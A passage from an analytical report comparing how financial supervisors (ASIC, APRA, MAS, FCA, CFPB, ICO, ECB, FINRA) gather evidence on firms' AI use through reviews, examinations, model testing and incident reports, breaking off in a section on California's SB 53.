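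For 13% of the use cases in operation, or about 63, ASIC recorded the technique as "not specified". Some firms regarded the technique as commercially sensitive. Others had not been able to get the information from their suppliers, so a supervisor could not obtain it by demanding documents from those firms. One firm complained that suppliers rarely offered more than "standard marketing literature".

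One of the main findings was that AI adoption was accelerating rapidly. The evidence includes a chart of the use cases firms still had in December 2023, grouped by the year they were deployed and leaving out those with no specified technique or clear date. It shows 42 from 2021, 86 from 2022 and 136 from 2023. But ASIC had no data on models that firms had already retired. Firms had more time to retire a model from 2018 than one from 2023, so the chart would slope upwards even if they had launched the same number every year. The chart therefore overstates the acceleration, though it is probably real, because the rise is steep over the last two years and few firms would scrap many models that quickly.

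The most important limit is that ASIC did not test what happened to consumers. Even for the black-box model, the review did not establish whether it rejected people who would have repaid their loans. To find out, examiners would have to obtain the applicants' data and check the scores. The evidence in Report 798 consists mostly of the two lower grades, statements by firms and documents they wrote for their own use.

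### The Australian review of large institutions

Australia's other main financial supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), oversees the financial soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds. In late 2025 it reviewed AI use at a group of the largest ones, and on 30 April 2026 it published a letter to every firm it regulates. APRA (2026) found that all the firms in the group were adopting AI, and that firms were moving from internal tools to customer-facing ones. Many were trying out or introducing AI to process loan applications or sort insurance claims.

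APRA found that many boards did not yet understand the technology well enough to challenge management about it. They relied too heavily on vendor presentations and summaries, and did not sufficiently examine risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. British firms had described a similar reliance on supplier assurances in their survey, but APRA found it among directors, whose job is to question such assurances. This makes interviews with directors less useful to a supervisor.

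APRA also saw gaps in how firms monitored models after launch, managed changes to them and retired them. Few firms had continuous checks that would promptly detect bias or a fall in accuracy. Firms relied instead on samples and one-off checks, which APRA considered a poor fit for models that can change over time. In 2024, ASIC had found that most of the firms it reviewed were monitoring their models. Both findings can be right, because a firm that reviews a model once a year is monitoring it, though not continuously.

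APRA also found staff using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases, firms had no technical barrier to stop them, and relied on telling staff the rules or catching breaches afterwards. Many Finnish companies had told their own supervisor that they banned tools such as ChatGPT. APRA's finding is a reason to ask what such a ban consists of, since firms would report both an instruction to staff and a blocked website as a ban.

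The letter gives much less detail about how APRA reached its findings. It does not give the number of firms or explain how APRA selected them, beyond their size. APRA calls the work a "targeted engagement" and a "deep-dive exercise", but does not say whether its staff read internal papers, interviewed managers or tested any systems. The finding that contracts often lacked clauses on audit rights and model updates probably came from reading contracts. The finding that staff used unapproved tools could have come from documents, system logs or what managers said.

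APRA also gives no figures for how common the problems were. It says few firms had a robust plan for replacing a critical AI supplier, but "few" could mean two firms out of six or five out of thirty. The lack of figures matters less to the firms, which have to meet APRA's expectations either way, than to a parliament or a researcher trying to judge how widespread the weaknesses are. Report 798 is more useful to them, although it is older.

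APRA may also have missed some of the worst cases because it studied only large institutions. The two firms in Report 798 whose controls had fallen behind their use of AI were both relatively small, and neither used or was developing generative AI. APRA expected its lessons to help firms at an earlier stage of adoption, but a small lender with one opaque credit model may have quite different problems from a large bank with a hundred AI projects.

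### Singapore's review of banks

In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, reviewed how banks manage the risks of AI models. It published the results on 5 December as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). According to Rahmat Lim's law firm notice, *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024), the paper sets out good practices that MAS observed during the review. For example, some banks had updated their risk policies to cover AI or had created forums where different departments oversee it together.

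The paper covers the whole life of a model, from recognising that a system counts as AI and entering it in an inventory to validating, monitoring and changing it. MAS devotes about nine pages to how banks develop models, five to deployment, monitoring and changes, and one to AI from outside suppliers. One page seems short, given how many of the Australian firms depended on suppliers.

A good practice reported in a review shows that at least one bank does something well, but not how many others do. A supervisor that combines the best inventory from one bank with the best monitoring from another can describe a standard that no single bank meets. This is useful for a bank that wants to improve, but it could easily give readers too favourable a view of the industry. ASIC avoided this by pairing better practices with poorer ones and giving the number of firms behind some of its findings.

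MAS has done more than the Australian authorities to turn its review into general standards. The review covered selected banks, but MAS stressed that its good practices should apply to other financial institutions too, according to K&L Gates' *Managing Artificial Intelligence* (2025). MAS later drew on the review and further discussions with firms to propose AI risk management guidelines for financial institutions, as Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes. Under the proposal, firms would assess the risk of each use of AI based on its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, then apply proportionate controls, including monitoring and change management.

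### The FCA's good and poor practice

The FCA drew the examples of good and poor practice it published on 19 October 2026 from more than one source, rather than from a single review of a chosen group of firms. Some came from AI Live Testing, a programme in which firms test AI systems in real-world conditions with the regulator's support and oversight, according to the trade publication FOW (2026). The FCA may therefore have seen some systems at work, which is better evidence than a written assurance. But firms volunteer for such programmes, so this is closer to a demonstration chosen by the firm than to a test chosen by the supervisor.

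Firms may also have helped define the standard. In May 2026 the FCA reopened an online consultation, the AI Input Zone, and asked what "good" looks like in safe and responsible AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Consulting is a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but if the replies shaped the examples, some examples may reflect what firms find convenient as well as what protects their customers.

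According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a republished briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover governance and accountability, operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working through disruption), and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones, under the Consumer Duty. These British rules require firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers.

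Lawyers disagreed about what the publication meant for firms. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expected tougher supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA had found at more than 200 financial companies. That is almost nine times as many firms as ASIC studied, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many firms the FCA looked at and how serious the failings were. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued that the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Both views could be right, and firms would then face enforcement against a standard they find unclear.

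Another FCA publication shows that a "review" can rest on little evidence. On 2 September 2026 the FCA published insights from a review of what advanced AI means for firms' cyber defences. The insights summarised observations that firms had reported to the FCA, as Regulation Tomorrow (2026) noted, and introduced no new rules or expectations. Like Finland's "thematic review", this one is closer to a survey than to Report 798 in the evidence it provides.

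### How quickly the findings age

The four publications compare as follows.

| Supervisor | Firms covered | Evidence gathered | Published | What followed or was planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | 23, with 624 use cases | December 2023 to June 2024 | October 2024 | Continued monitoring, and enforcement where needed |
| MAS | Selected banks | Mid-2024 | 5 December 2024 | Proposed guidelines for financial institutions |
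| APRA | Large institutions, number undisclosed | Late 2025 | 30 April 2026 | Reviews of firms, thematic work and contact with AI suppliers |
| FCA | No single sample | Several programmes and supervisory work | 19 October 2026 | Expectations for AI agents |

ASIC's main data were ten months old when it published them. In December 2023, the 23 firms had 22 generative AI use cases in operation and 26 in development. If they had launched all 26 before the report came out in October 2024, the number in operation would have more than doubled. ASIC warned that its picture of how firms used AI could change quickly.

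Findings about how firms behave probably stay accurate for longer than findings about which AI tools they use. A firm that had lost track of its models in December 2023 is unlikely to have had a perfect register by October 2024, and in late 2025 APRA still found weak monitoring of AI tools after launch. A thematic review is therefore a reasonable way to learn what firms neglect, even though it is a poor guide to the tools they are using this month.

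The delay before the report is published also affects the supervisor less than everyone else. ASIC's staff could read the paper about the black box as soon as the firm sent it, and could have raised it with the firm the same week. Other lenders with similar models had to wait for the report. Supervisors could shorten that wait by issuing a brief warning once they see the same fault at several firms, and publishing the full analysis later.

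### What anonymity gains and costs

Neither Australian authority named the firms it reviewed. A supervisor can often compel a firm to hand over documents, but it also relies on managers to explain them frankly, and managers are likely to be more guarded if their words could appear beside the firm's name. Anonymity also made it easier for ASIC to quote from an embarrassing committee paper. If ASIC had named the lender, the firm's lawyers would probably have contested the wording, and publication might have taken even longer.

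This harms the firm's customers. Someone whom the lender refused after a low score from the black box cannot learn that the firm could not explain the score, so they have little reason to complain or ask for a new decision. Outsiders also cannot check whether the simpler model that replaced the black box treated applicants any better.

Anonymous findings also put less pressure on other firms, because each can assume the criticism is about somebody else. ASIC tried to counter this by giving firms eleven groups of questions to ask themselves, starting with whether they know where they use AI. A firm that answers honestly may find its own gaps, but nobody checks the answers.

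Supervisors could publish much more without naming firms. ASIC gave the number of firms behind some of its findings and disclosed that the two worst-placed firms were relatively small. This does not seem to have exposed any of the 23 firms. APRA could have done the same. In a group of three or four well-known banks, even a simple count might identify a firm, but that would only justify leaving out some details.

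### Whether firms fix what reviewers find

The lender with the black-box model replaced it. But the internal report had already proposed revising the model, and ASIC describes the replacement as the firm's own step to make its scoring explainable. The replacement is therefore weak evidence that thematic reviews lead firms to fix their faults.

Many of the other improvements in Report 798 were still plans. Of the 14 firms that intended to use more AI, 13 had begun or were planning to strengthen their governance, and only one appeared to have done so before expanding. Firms have an incentive to mention such plans when a supervisor asks about their controls. ASIC categorised the two firms whose controls lagged behind their use of AI as "immediate action required", but the report does not record what they did next.

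Report 798 warned the whole industry about weak monitoring, opaque suppliers and controls that lagged behind adoption. A year and a half later, APRA found all of these problems at large institutions, which suggests that publishing the warnings was not enough. The two reviews are not a proper before-and-after comparison, however, because the authorities studied different groups of firms for different purposes, and AI use had grown in between. A supervisor could test this better by returning to the same firms with the same questions and publishing how many had fixed each problem.

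Supervisors have mostly followed up with more guidance. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), published in November 2026, sets out what the British regulator expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services. The same month, the regulator announced a collection of real-world examples of AI adoption to help firms spot trends and opportunities (FCA, 2026). Neither the guidance nor the collection shows whether a firm with poor practices in October had improved them.

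Guidance changes what firms write down. The briefing that LawFuel republished advised firms to compare their AI use cases with the FCA's good and poor practices, and to be ready to show how they meet its expectations. Some firms will respond by improving their controls, but others will mainly improve their paperwork. Supervisors will then find it harder to tell good firms from bad ones by reading their documents, because firms will have written more of them with supervisors in mind.

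APRA has threatened stronger action, including enforcement, against firms that do not manage their AI risks adequately. It also plans to review individual institutions, and in these reviews its staff could pick a model themselves and check whether anyone is monitoring it.

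## On-site examinations and direct testing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises how American lenders treat their customers, has already run such tests. Its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations in which staff built alternative versions of card lenders' credit-scoring models. For most of the models reviewed, they found a version that appeared to predict default about as well as the lender's own while narrowing the gaps between racial groups. The lenders could hardly have disclosed this in a survey, because they had not properly searched for such versions themselves.

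An examination can reveal that a firm is mistaken about its own AI, as well as that it is hiding something. But many official statements that sound like examination findings are based on conversations with firms.

### From notice to findings

Examiners usually write some weeks before a visit to name its subject and ask for documents. They would ask the lender discussed earlier, whose credit model may have nobody monitoring it, for its list of models, the report by whoever checked the credit model before launch, the monitoring policy, and the minutes of any committee that discussed the model. They read these before they arrive, partly to decide what to ask for next.

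On site, examiners interview people separately. The head of risk may describe the policy, while the analyst who is supposed to run the monthly check says the data feed broke in the spring. Examiners can also find that nobody is in charge. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026) describes banks that split responsibility for AI between IT, data scientists, business lines and control functions without making anyone clearly accountable. Machado sits on the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. An examiner could uncover such a split in an afternoon by asking each department who would switch the model off if it went wrong.

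The examiners then draw a sample of records, such as loan applications that the model scored last year. If a share *q* of all records has a certain fault, a random sample of *n* records contains at least one faulty record with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Sixty records give a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one application in twenty, but only a 45% chance of catching one that affects one in a hundred. Catching the rarer fault with 95% probability would take about 300 records. The formula holds only if the examiners draw the records at random, because a lender that picks the files itself can leave out every faulty one.

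Next, the examiners follow one decision through the whole system. For a refused applicant, they compare the application form with the values that reached the model, then check which version of the model produced the score, what cut-off the lender applied, whether a person looked at the case and what the lender wrote in the refusal letter. This can reveal faults that don't appear in any policy document, such as software that treats a missing income as zero.

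Examiners can trace a decision only if the firm kept the records. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the body that oversees American brokerage firms, suggests that firms using generative AI store prompts and outputs and track which version of the model they used and when. Without those logs, an examiner could only ask the model the same question again, and a generative model may give a different answer.

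The examiners can also test the model itself. They can recalculate its error rate, change one detail in an application to see how the score moves, or run thousands of past applications through the model and compare the results for different groups. For a customer-service chatbot, they could write questions whose right answers they know. By the formula above, 500 random questions would have a 92% chance of exposing a fault that appears in one answer out of 200.

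Finally, the supervisor sends the firm its findings, tells it what to change and reviews its reply. A supervisor with enforcement powers can also take enforcement action. The CFPB notes that its enforcement staff may find additional violations after examiners refer a case to them.

### A control on paper and a control that works

Examiners can complete nearly all of these steps and learn that a control exists without learning whether it works. The table shows the difference for five common controls.

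| Control | Evidence that it exists | Test of whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly monitoring of a model | A policy and a file of reports | Recalculate the error rate for one month, and find out what staff did when it last rose |
| Human review of refusals | A procedure that names the reviewer | Give reviewers some cases with deliberately wrong scores and count how many they catch |
| Model register | The register itself | Search software logs and supplier invoices for models that are missing from it |
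| Ban on public chatbots | An instruction to staff | Try to open a chatbot on an office computer |
| Reasons given to refused applicants | An approved template | Change the factor named in the letter and see whether the score changes |

Most of the tests in the last column take little effort. Anyone can try to open a website, and doing so would have exposed the missing technical barriers that APRA found.

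If an examiner finds that human reviewers never overrule the model, the reviewers may be approving everything without reading it, or the model may usually be right. The examiner can tell which only by testing the reviewers on cases with known errors, and would have to do this as an exercise so that no real applicant is harmed.

### How the CFPB tested card lenders' models

American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The bureau's examiners looked for two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means using a forbidden characteristic, or a proxy for it, to make decisions. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others, even though the lender could meet its business needs with a less harmful rule.

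The examiners first compared which applicants received a card and at what price, and found that Black and Hispanic applicants had disproportionately worse outcomes than white applicants. They then looked for the cause and found that certain scoring models contributed to the gaps in several card products, particularly for Black applicants. Their analysis suggested that some of this came from how the lenders had built or used the models.

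A lender could reply that its model only predicts who will repay, and that any fairer model would lose money. The CFPB tested this claim by building alternatives with freely available software that automatically searches for less biased models. The comparison was fair to the lender because the CFPB kept the lender's credit strategy, machine-learning algorithm and external settings the same.

The bureau does not name the debiasing software, but one common method is to train a model to minimise *E* + *λD*, where *E* is the model's prediction error, *D* measures the gap between groups, and *λ* sets how heavily that gap counts. Setting *λ* to zero gives ordinary training, which minimises error alone. As the software raises *λ*, it produces a series of models with smaller gaps and, usually, somewhat larger errors. The examiner then looks for a model with a much smaller gap and barely more error.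 Such models often exist because a lender has many pieces of information about each applicant, and different ways of weighing them can predict default about equally well while ranking individual applicants differently.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, a ratio of 70%. An alternative model with almost the same prediction error approves 59% and 50%, which raises the ratio to 85%. With the alternative, 800 more of every 10,000 Black applicants would get a card. These figures are invented because the CFPB did not publish the size of the disparities it found or how far the alternatives reduced them.

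The bureau called its models "potential" alternatives, and this caution was justified. A lender knows whether its customers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. An alternative model that approves different people will approve some the lender refused, and past repayments cannot directly show whether they would repay. Two models that are equally accurate on past customers could therefore perform differently on new ones.

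Race is also hard to measure. American card lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so analysts usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates tend to make racial gaps look smaller than they are, but can also distort them in other ways.

Even with these weaknesses, this is much stronger evidence than a survey or document review could provide. The supervisor chose the models, held the important conditions fixed and did the calculations itself. It also determined whether some applicants did worse because of how the firm had built its model, a question that ASIC's review had left open for the "black box" lender.

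The evidence is much weaker on how common the problem is. To keep firms anonymous, the bureau writes "institutions" even when a finding may concern only one, so a reader cannot tell whether one card lender had these faults or ten. The bureau also chose which lenders to examine. The results show that better models were probably available at the lenders concerned, but not that the whole industry uses needlessly discriminatory ones.

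The examiners told the lenders to test their models for disparities and, where they found any, to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The lenders also had to document which business need each model served and how they would measure that need. A lender that cared about accuracy, for instance, had to record how much accuracy each alternative gained or lost and why it chose its model. By January 2025 the lenders had begun to develop processes for these searches.

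Such records would make the next examination easier, since an examiner could repeat the lender's comparison and check the result. But a lender might run a half-hearted search and document it carefully. Examiners could catch this with the bureau's own method, by searching again to see whether they find a much better model than the lender did.

### A thousand inputs and the reasons for a refusal

The same programme found that some car lenders' models had more than a thousand input variables, including many that lenders do not traditionally use to score credit. A variable that seems harmless, or a combination of variables, can stand in for race or another forbidden characteristic. A thousand variables form 499,500 pairs, so nobody could check even the pairs by hand.

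The lenders had no process to ensure adequate review of variables for discrimination before they went into a model. The CFPB found that lenders kept any variable that their analysis showed made some contribution to accuracy, and did not have to assess how large the contribution was. They kept some of these variables even though they may have predicted prohibited characteristics, and did not consider substitutes. A lender that never measures a variable's contribution won't know whether it is using one that adds almost nothing to accuracy but closely tracks race, which would be hard to defend.

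Examiners told the lenders to review variables before using them, checking how each related to creditworthiness and whether it might act as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. They also told them to look for less discriminatory models. The examination had gone well beyond policies, but the lenders had so far responded with proposed new policies and procedures, which the exam teams were still reviewing when the bureau published its findings. Only another round of testing could show whether the models had improved.

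Other examinations looked at how lenders explain refusals to applicants. American lenders must give each refused applicant specific reasons that describe the factors that actually counted. These are easy to identify in a formula of ten terms, but with a thousand-variable model, a lender often relies on a second method to explain the score afterwards, and that method can be wrong.

Suppose a lender's refusal letter cites a short credit history, but the score hardly changes when an examiner lengthens the history in the data. The applicant might wait two years, apply again and be refused again. Correlated variables make this problem worse, because two explanation methods can attribute different shares of the score to each variable and so produce different reasons for the same refusal.

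The lenders had not checked whether their method of selecting reasons produced accurate ones. The bureau told them to test it, and they responded with updated policies and reports on their efforts to do so. The exam team was also reviewing these reports. The published finding is only that the lenders had not validated their methods, so the reasons in their letters may well have been accurate all along. However, neither a lender nor its supervisor has grounds to rely on an untested control.

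### What became of the bureau's work

Testing models required people supervisors have not traditionally employed. The CFPB had set up a programme for technologists, including data scientists and software engineers, who worked alongside examiners, lawyers and economists. According to a podcast by the law firm Troutman, the bureau had said in a comment letter that it expected lenders to search for less discriminatory models and that it would search for them itself during examinations. It then carried out a series of such examinations, and published the special edition on the last Friday before the change of administration in January 2025.

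In an April 2025 memo, the new leadership called for half as many examinations. It also told staff to pursue racial discrimination only where it was intentional and had identified victims, and not to act against lending bias on statistical evidence alone. In November 2025 the bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from the regulation that implements the lending discrimination law.

These changes do not make the earlier findings wrong, but they remove much of the reason to look for similar ones. The case against the card models was based on statistics and on the models being harsher than they needed to be. Examiners did not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. Under the memo, the same results would not have been enough to act on. The duty to give refused applicants accurate reasons is less vulnerable to such changes, because it is written into the law itself and does not depend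 on disparate impact.

Model testing depends on scarce specialists and on managers who want to know the answer. A change of leadership can therefore deprive a supervisor of its best source of evidence, even though its legal power to examine firms remains and its methods still work. A survey can survive such a change fairly easily because it needs only a few staff and a form.

### Recruitment tools and audits by consent

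The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, audited several developers and providers of AI hiring tools, which find candidates, screen applications and help select people (ICO, 2024). All the companies consented. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and produced 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*.

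BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) reports that auditors found some tools that guessed a candidate's gender and ethnicity from their name, and some that let recruiters filter candidates by protected characteristics. A visiting auditor can see such a filter by opening the software, but a provider asked about its fairness policy might not think to mention it. The auditors also found companies collecting more personal information than they needed.

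Guessing ethnicity from names, as some hiring tools do, is awkwardly similar to how analysts check American lenders for bias. But the analysts study thousands of applicants to detect discrimination, while a hiring tool attaches a guess to one person's file. A provider that wants to test its tool for racial bias also needs to know candidates' ethnicity, but asking them is more accurate than guessing.

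Many of the providers monitored their tools for accuracy and bias and took corrective action, as A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment* notes, though some had not tested accuracy. The auditors made nearly 300 recommendations, but that number is a poor measure of how bad the tools were. It depends on how many companies took part and how finely the auditors divided up their advice, and a request to clarify a privacy notice counts as much as a request to remove a discriminatory filter.

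Companies had to agree to be audited, so those in the sample were probably more compliant than the market as a whole. A company with an obviously unlawful product has little reason to invite the regulator in. The ICO can legally impose an audit, so refusing might have drawn unwelcome attention, but a company could still judge that less risky than agreeing. The audits also excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*. The findings therefore do not cover generative AI chatbots that interview candidates or software that analyses their faces.

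The companies accepted all of the recommendations, at least in part. This is promising, but accepting a recommendation commits a company to very little if the auditors don't return. A provider that rewrote its privacy notice but kept the filter could count as having "partially accepted" the recommendations. The auditors would need to examine the same products again to find out what had changed.

Data protection law applies to companies in almost every industry, so the ICO was able to go directly to the developers of hiring tools instead of asking each employer what its supplier had said. A bank supervisor usually lacks that option. One audit of a widely used hiring tool can help job seekers at every company that uses it.

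### Inspections and workshops at the European Central Bank

*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of information the ECB uses to follow banks' AI. The ECB collects data each year from all the large banks it supervises, 110 of which reported for 2024. It also runs a programme of on-site inspections, then in its fourth year, which assessed particular banks' digital strategies and the technology behind them, including AI. In 2025 it held a series of informal workshops with 13 banks that had reported using AI for credit scoring or fraud detection.

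Nearly all the detail about AI comes from the workshops. About half of the 13 banks had created policies or committees specifically for AI, and most used tools that help explain a model's results. None let a model keep learning on its own after launch. A few did not seem to fully understand how some of their models reached their results, and only a few reported effectively applying data management standards to AI.

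In an annex, the ECB (2025) describes the workshops as exploratory and says that the material is not a supervisory assessment. Singh and colleagues also warn against generalising from a small sample and high-level information. An inspection could test claims such as the banks' statement that their models do not learn after launch, because staff could compare the model in use with the version that the bank approved.

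Banks told the workshops that they were well placed to use AI while managing its risks. In a February 2026 speech, Machado repeated this message and agreed that banks' long experience with complex models is an asset, but also criticised unclear accountability and called for more effective oversight by senior managers. Banks' confidence is therefore doubtful evidence of how well they control AI.

The inspections receive much less space. Inspectors repeatedly found that banks struggle to monitor the financial effect of their digital projects, and the same difficulty with AI came up in the workshops. Machado added that targeted reviews and inspections in 2024 and 2025 had confirmed the rise in AI adoption. That is a modest result for such a powerful method, since the annual data collection already showed that more than 85% of the large banks use AI. The inspectors presumably learned more about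 individual banks, but supervisors normally keep inspection reports confidential.

In 2026 the ECB again held workshops, this time to find out how banks were using generative AI, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources (Insurance Journal, 2026). Targeted sessions like these are a reasonable first step with an unfamiliar technology, because inspectors need to know what to look for. But the ECB was still relying mainly on what banks chose to tell it about the newest systems.

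### FINRA's findings on generative AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, oversees American brokerage firms under federal law and examines them regularly. Its 2026 annual oversight report is meant to give insight into findings from its regulatory operations, but the new section on generative AI lists no failings that examiners discovered. The section draws on a survey of firms and on contact with other regulators. Its main factual finding is that firms most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. The rest sets out risks and things that firms may want to consider.

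FINRA's work on AI agents similarly drew on conversations that staff held with numerous firms, partly as routine risk monitoring. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists six types of agent that brokerage firms were beginning to explore, including some that write software and some that execute trades. The list is useful for learning what to look for, but a firm describing its own trading agent would probably say little about any wrong orders it had placed.

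FINRA's 2027 oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. Almazora (2026) writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they were using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. In the report, FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping detailed logs of what they do and making clear who can shut them down. It also suggests keeping agents out of trading and payment systems, which would rule out the trade execution agents on Ruppert's list.

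According to Almazora's article, the same report says that FINRA's own reviews on private credit funds in 2025 and 2026 found uneven supervision, vague procedures and inconsistent disclosure of how funds value their holdings. The article describes no such findings on AI, only a usage figure, a set of risks and suggested safeguards. Since FINRA published its findings on private credit, the difference may mean that it has not yet examined many AI systems in depth.

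The 25% also counts only firms that told FINRA they use generative AI. Some brokers may use it without having reported it, and others may have started reporting tools they already had. The doubling probably reflects a real increase, since other surveys show AI spreading quickly, but it doesn't show how many firms can control the tools they have bought.

### The right to see data and source code

To repeat what the CFPB did, a supervisor needs the model, the data and permission to use both. The EU's AI Act gives its market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce it, unusually clear rights to these. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must give the authorities full access to their documentation and to the data they used to train, validate and test the systems. An authority can ask for remote access through a technical connection, so it does not have to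 rely on a copy that the provider prepared.

Source code is harder to get. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted tests and checks based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Putting these checks first makes sense because a supervisor usually learns more from testing a learned model on data than from reading the program that runs it. But a provider could delay by arguing over whether the authority had exhausted them.

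High-risk uses include scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants, the subjects of the American and British examples above. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category. The national financial supervisor will normally be the authority for AI that banks and other regulated firms use directly in their financial services, so Finland's FIN-FSA was preparing for the role.

The Act also extends supervisors' powers to suppliers, because its duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system even if that provider is a software company with no financial licence. If a lender rents its scoring system, the authority can ask the company that built it for the training data, even if that company refused to tell the lender. Supervisors may still not get access to a general-purpose model inside such a system, because a different part of the Act covers those models.

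The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. Even on the original timetable, authorities would have had only four months to use these rights by now, so there is no record of how well access works or how often providers resist it.

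American supervisors' powers over suppliers depend on whether the customer is a bank or a credit union. Federal bank supervisors can examine firms that provide certain services to banks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the oversight of AI in finance in a May 2025 report. It found that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions, could not examine their technology suppliers, although credit unions increasingly depend on those suppliers for AI.

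The GAO also found that the credit union supervisor's guidance on managing model risks was too narrow and lacked detail. Without an agreed standard, examiners can still tell a firm that it has no monitoring at all, but they will find it harder to insist that checking once a year is not often enough.

### What examiners still miss

Most firms never receive an on-site AI examination. A supervisor with 400 firms and enough staff for 20 such examinations a year would take 20 years to reach them all, and the first firm's models would have been replaced long before then. Supervisors sensibly choose the largest firms or those they already suspect. Choosing the largest overlooks small lenders, while choosing those under suspicion makes the industry look worse than it is.

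Advance notice gives the firm time to prepare. In three weeks a lender can add missing models to its register, read monitoring reports it had neglected and rehearse its staff. It cannot easily change last year's decisions or the dates that a computer system stamped on its records, so examiners can ask for old records and choose the month only after they arrive. Preparation also does some good if it gets the lender to read the neglected reports.

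The shortage of technical staff is the hardest constraint to remove. Singh and colleagues say that the ECB plans to consult outside experts and expand its own skills. Any competent examiner can follow a refused application through a lender's files, but building a less discriminatory model takes a data scientist who understands lending. Supervisors with few such specialists could write each test once and run it at many firms, as long as the firms supply their data in a common format.

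The system can also change after the examiners leave. If the banks in the ECB's workshops are right that their models do not learn by themselves, a test result should hold until somebody retrains or replaces the model or the customers change. The supervisor can then ask for a new test. It is harder to know how long a result will hold for a rented model, because the supplier may update it, and APRA found that contracts often lacked clauses on such updates.

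A supervisor could record which version of the AI system it tested and direct the firm to repeat the test after every change and keep the results for the next visit. Because the firm would be running these tests itself, examiners would need to rerun some of them. Between visits, the supervisor would learn of a new fault only if the firm or an employee reported it.

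## Incident reports

Suppose the data feed behind the lender's credit model breaks in March, and the software starts treating missing incomes as zero. For two months the lender refuses loans to people who would have repaid. No examiner is due and the next survey is a year away, so the supervisor is relying on the lender to send an incident report. But nobody at the lender reads the monitoring reports, so nobody there knows about the error.

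Incident reports, when they arrive, describe actual failures, and the supervisor doesn't need to know in advance what to ask. But the number of reports is easy to misread, because it depends on how closely firms watch their systems as well as how often those systems fail.

### From an event to a report

Someone has to notice an event, and someone has to judge that it meets the legal definition. The firm then has to file a report, and the authority's staff have to understand it.

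AI failures are harder to notice than most technology failures. When a payment system goes down, customers call within minutes. A credit model with bad inputs keeps producing scores that look normal, and a refused applicant has no way of knowing that the score was wrong. Only around half of the firms that completed the 2026 British survey reported ongoing monitoring, so at the others such an error could continue for months.

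The person who notices a problem may not know the reporting rules. An analyst at the lender might spot the broken feed, fix it and log it as a data problem, while the compliance department, which knows the rules, never sees the log. If the log does reach the lawyers, they may read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly, because a report could lead to an examination.

An authority may not recognise an AI incident even when a firm reports it honestly. If the lender writes that a data feed was faulty for eight weeks, a busy official may file the report with cable faults and power cuts. The FSB's members have already had trouble identifying AI events in their cyber reports.

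### A hundred events

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 reportable events happen in a year. Firms notice 60% of them, recognise half of those as reportable, and report 80% of the ones they recognise. The authority receives reports on only 24 of the 100 events (100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8).

If firms improve their monitoring and notice 90% of events, the authority receives 36 reports, 50% more than before, even though nothing has become less safe. The table shows other ways the total could change.

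| Case | Events | Noticed | Recognised | Filed | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24 |
| Better monitoring | 100 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36 |
| More events | 150 | 60% | 50% | 80% | 36 |
| Better monitoring and fewer events | 70 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 25 |
| Firms file every event they recognise | 100 | 60% | 50% | 100% | 30 |

The authority sees only the last column, so it cannot tell better monitoring from a 50% rise in dangerous events, and it might conclude that nothing had changed when events had fallen by 30%. A newspaper that reported "AI incidents up by half" could be mistaking a rise in reports for a rise in incidents.

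Of the 76 events missing from the authority's files at the start, firms failed to notice 40, noticed 30 but did not recognise them as reportable, and knowingly withheld only six. A fine for failing to file mainly affects those six. Concealment could matter much more with different percentages, and firms may be most likely to conceal the worst events. But a supervisor that wants more reports should probably start with monitoring and a clearer definition of what firms must report.

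A supervisor can also estimate what share of incidents firms report. If 20 incidents come to light through customers, victims or journalists, and firms had reported five of them, the reporting rate among those incidents is 25%. This estimate is rough, because incidents that outsiders can see are probably also easier for firms to notice.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" since 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of incident.

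| Event | Harm or danger required |
|---|---|
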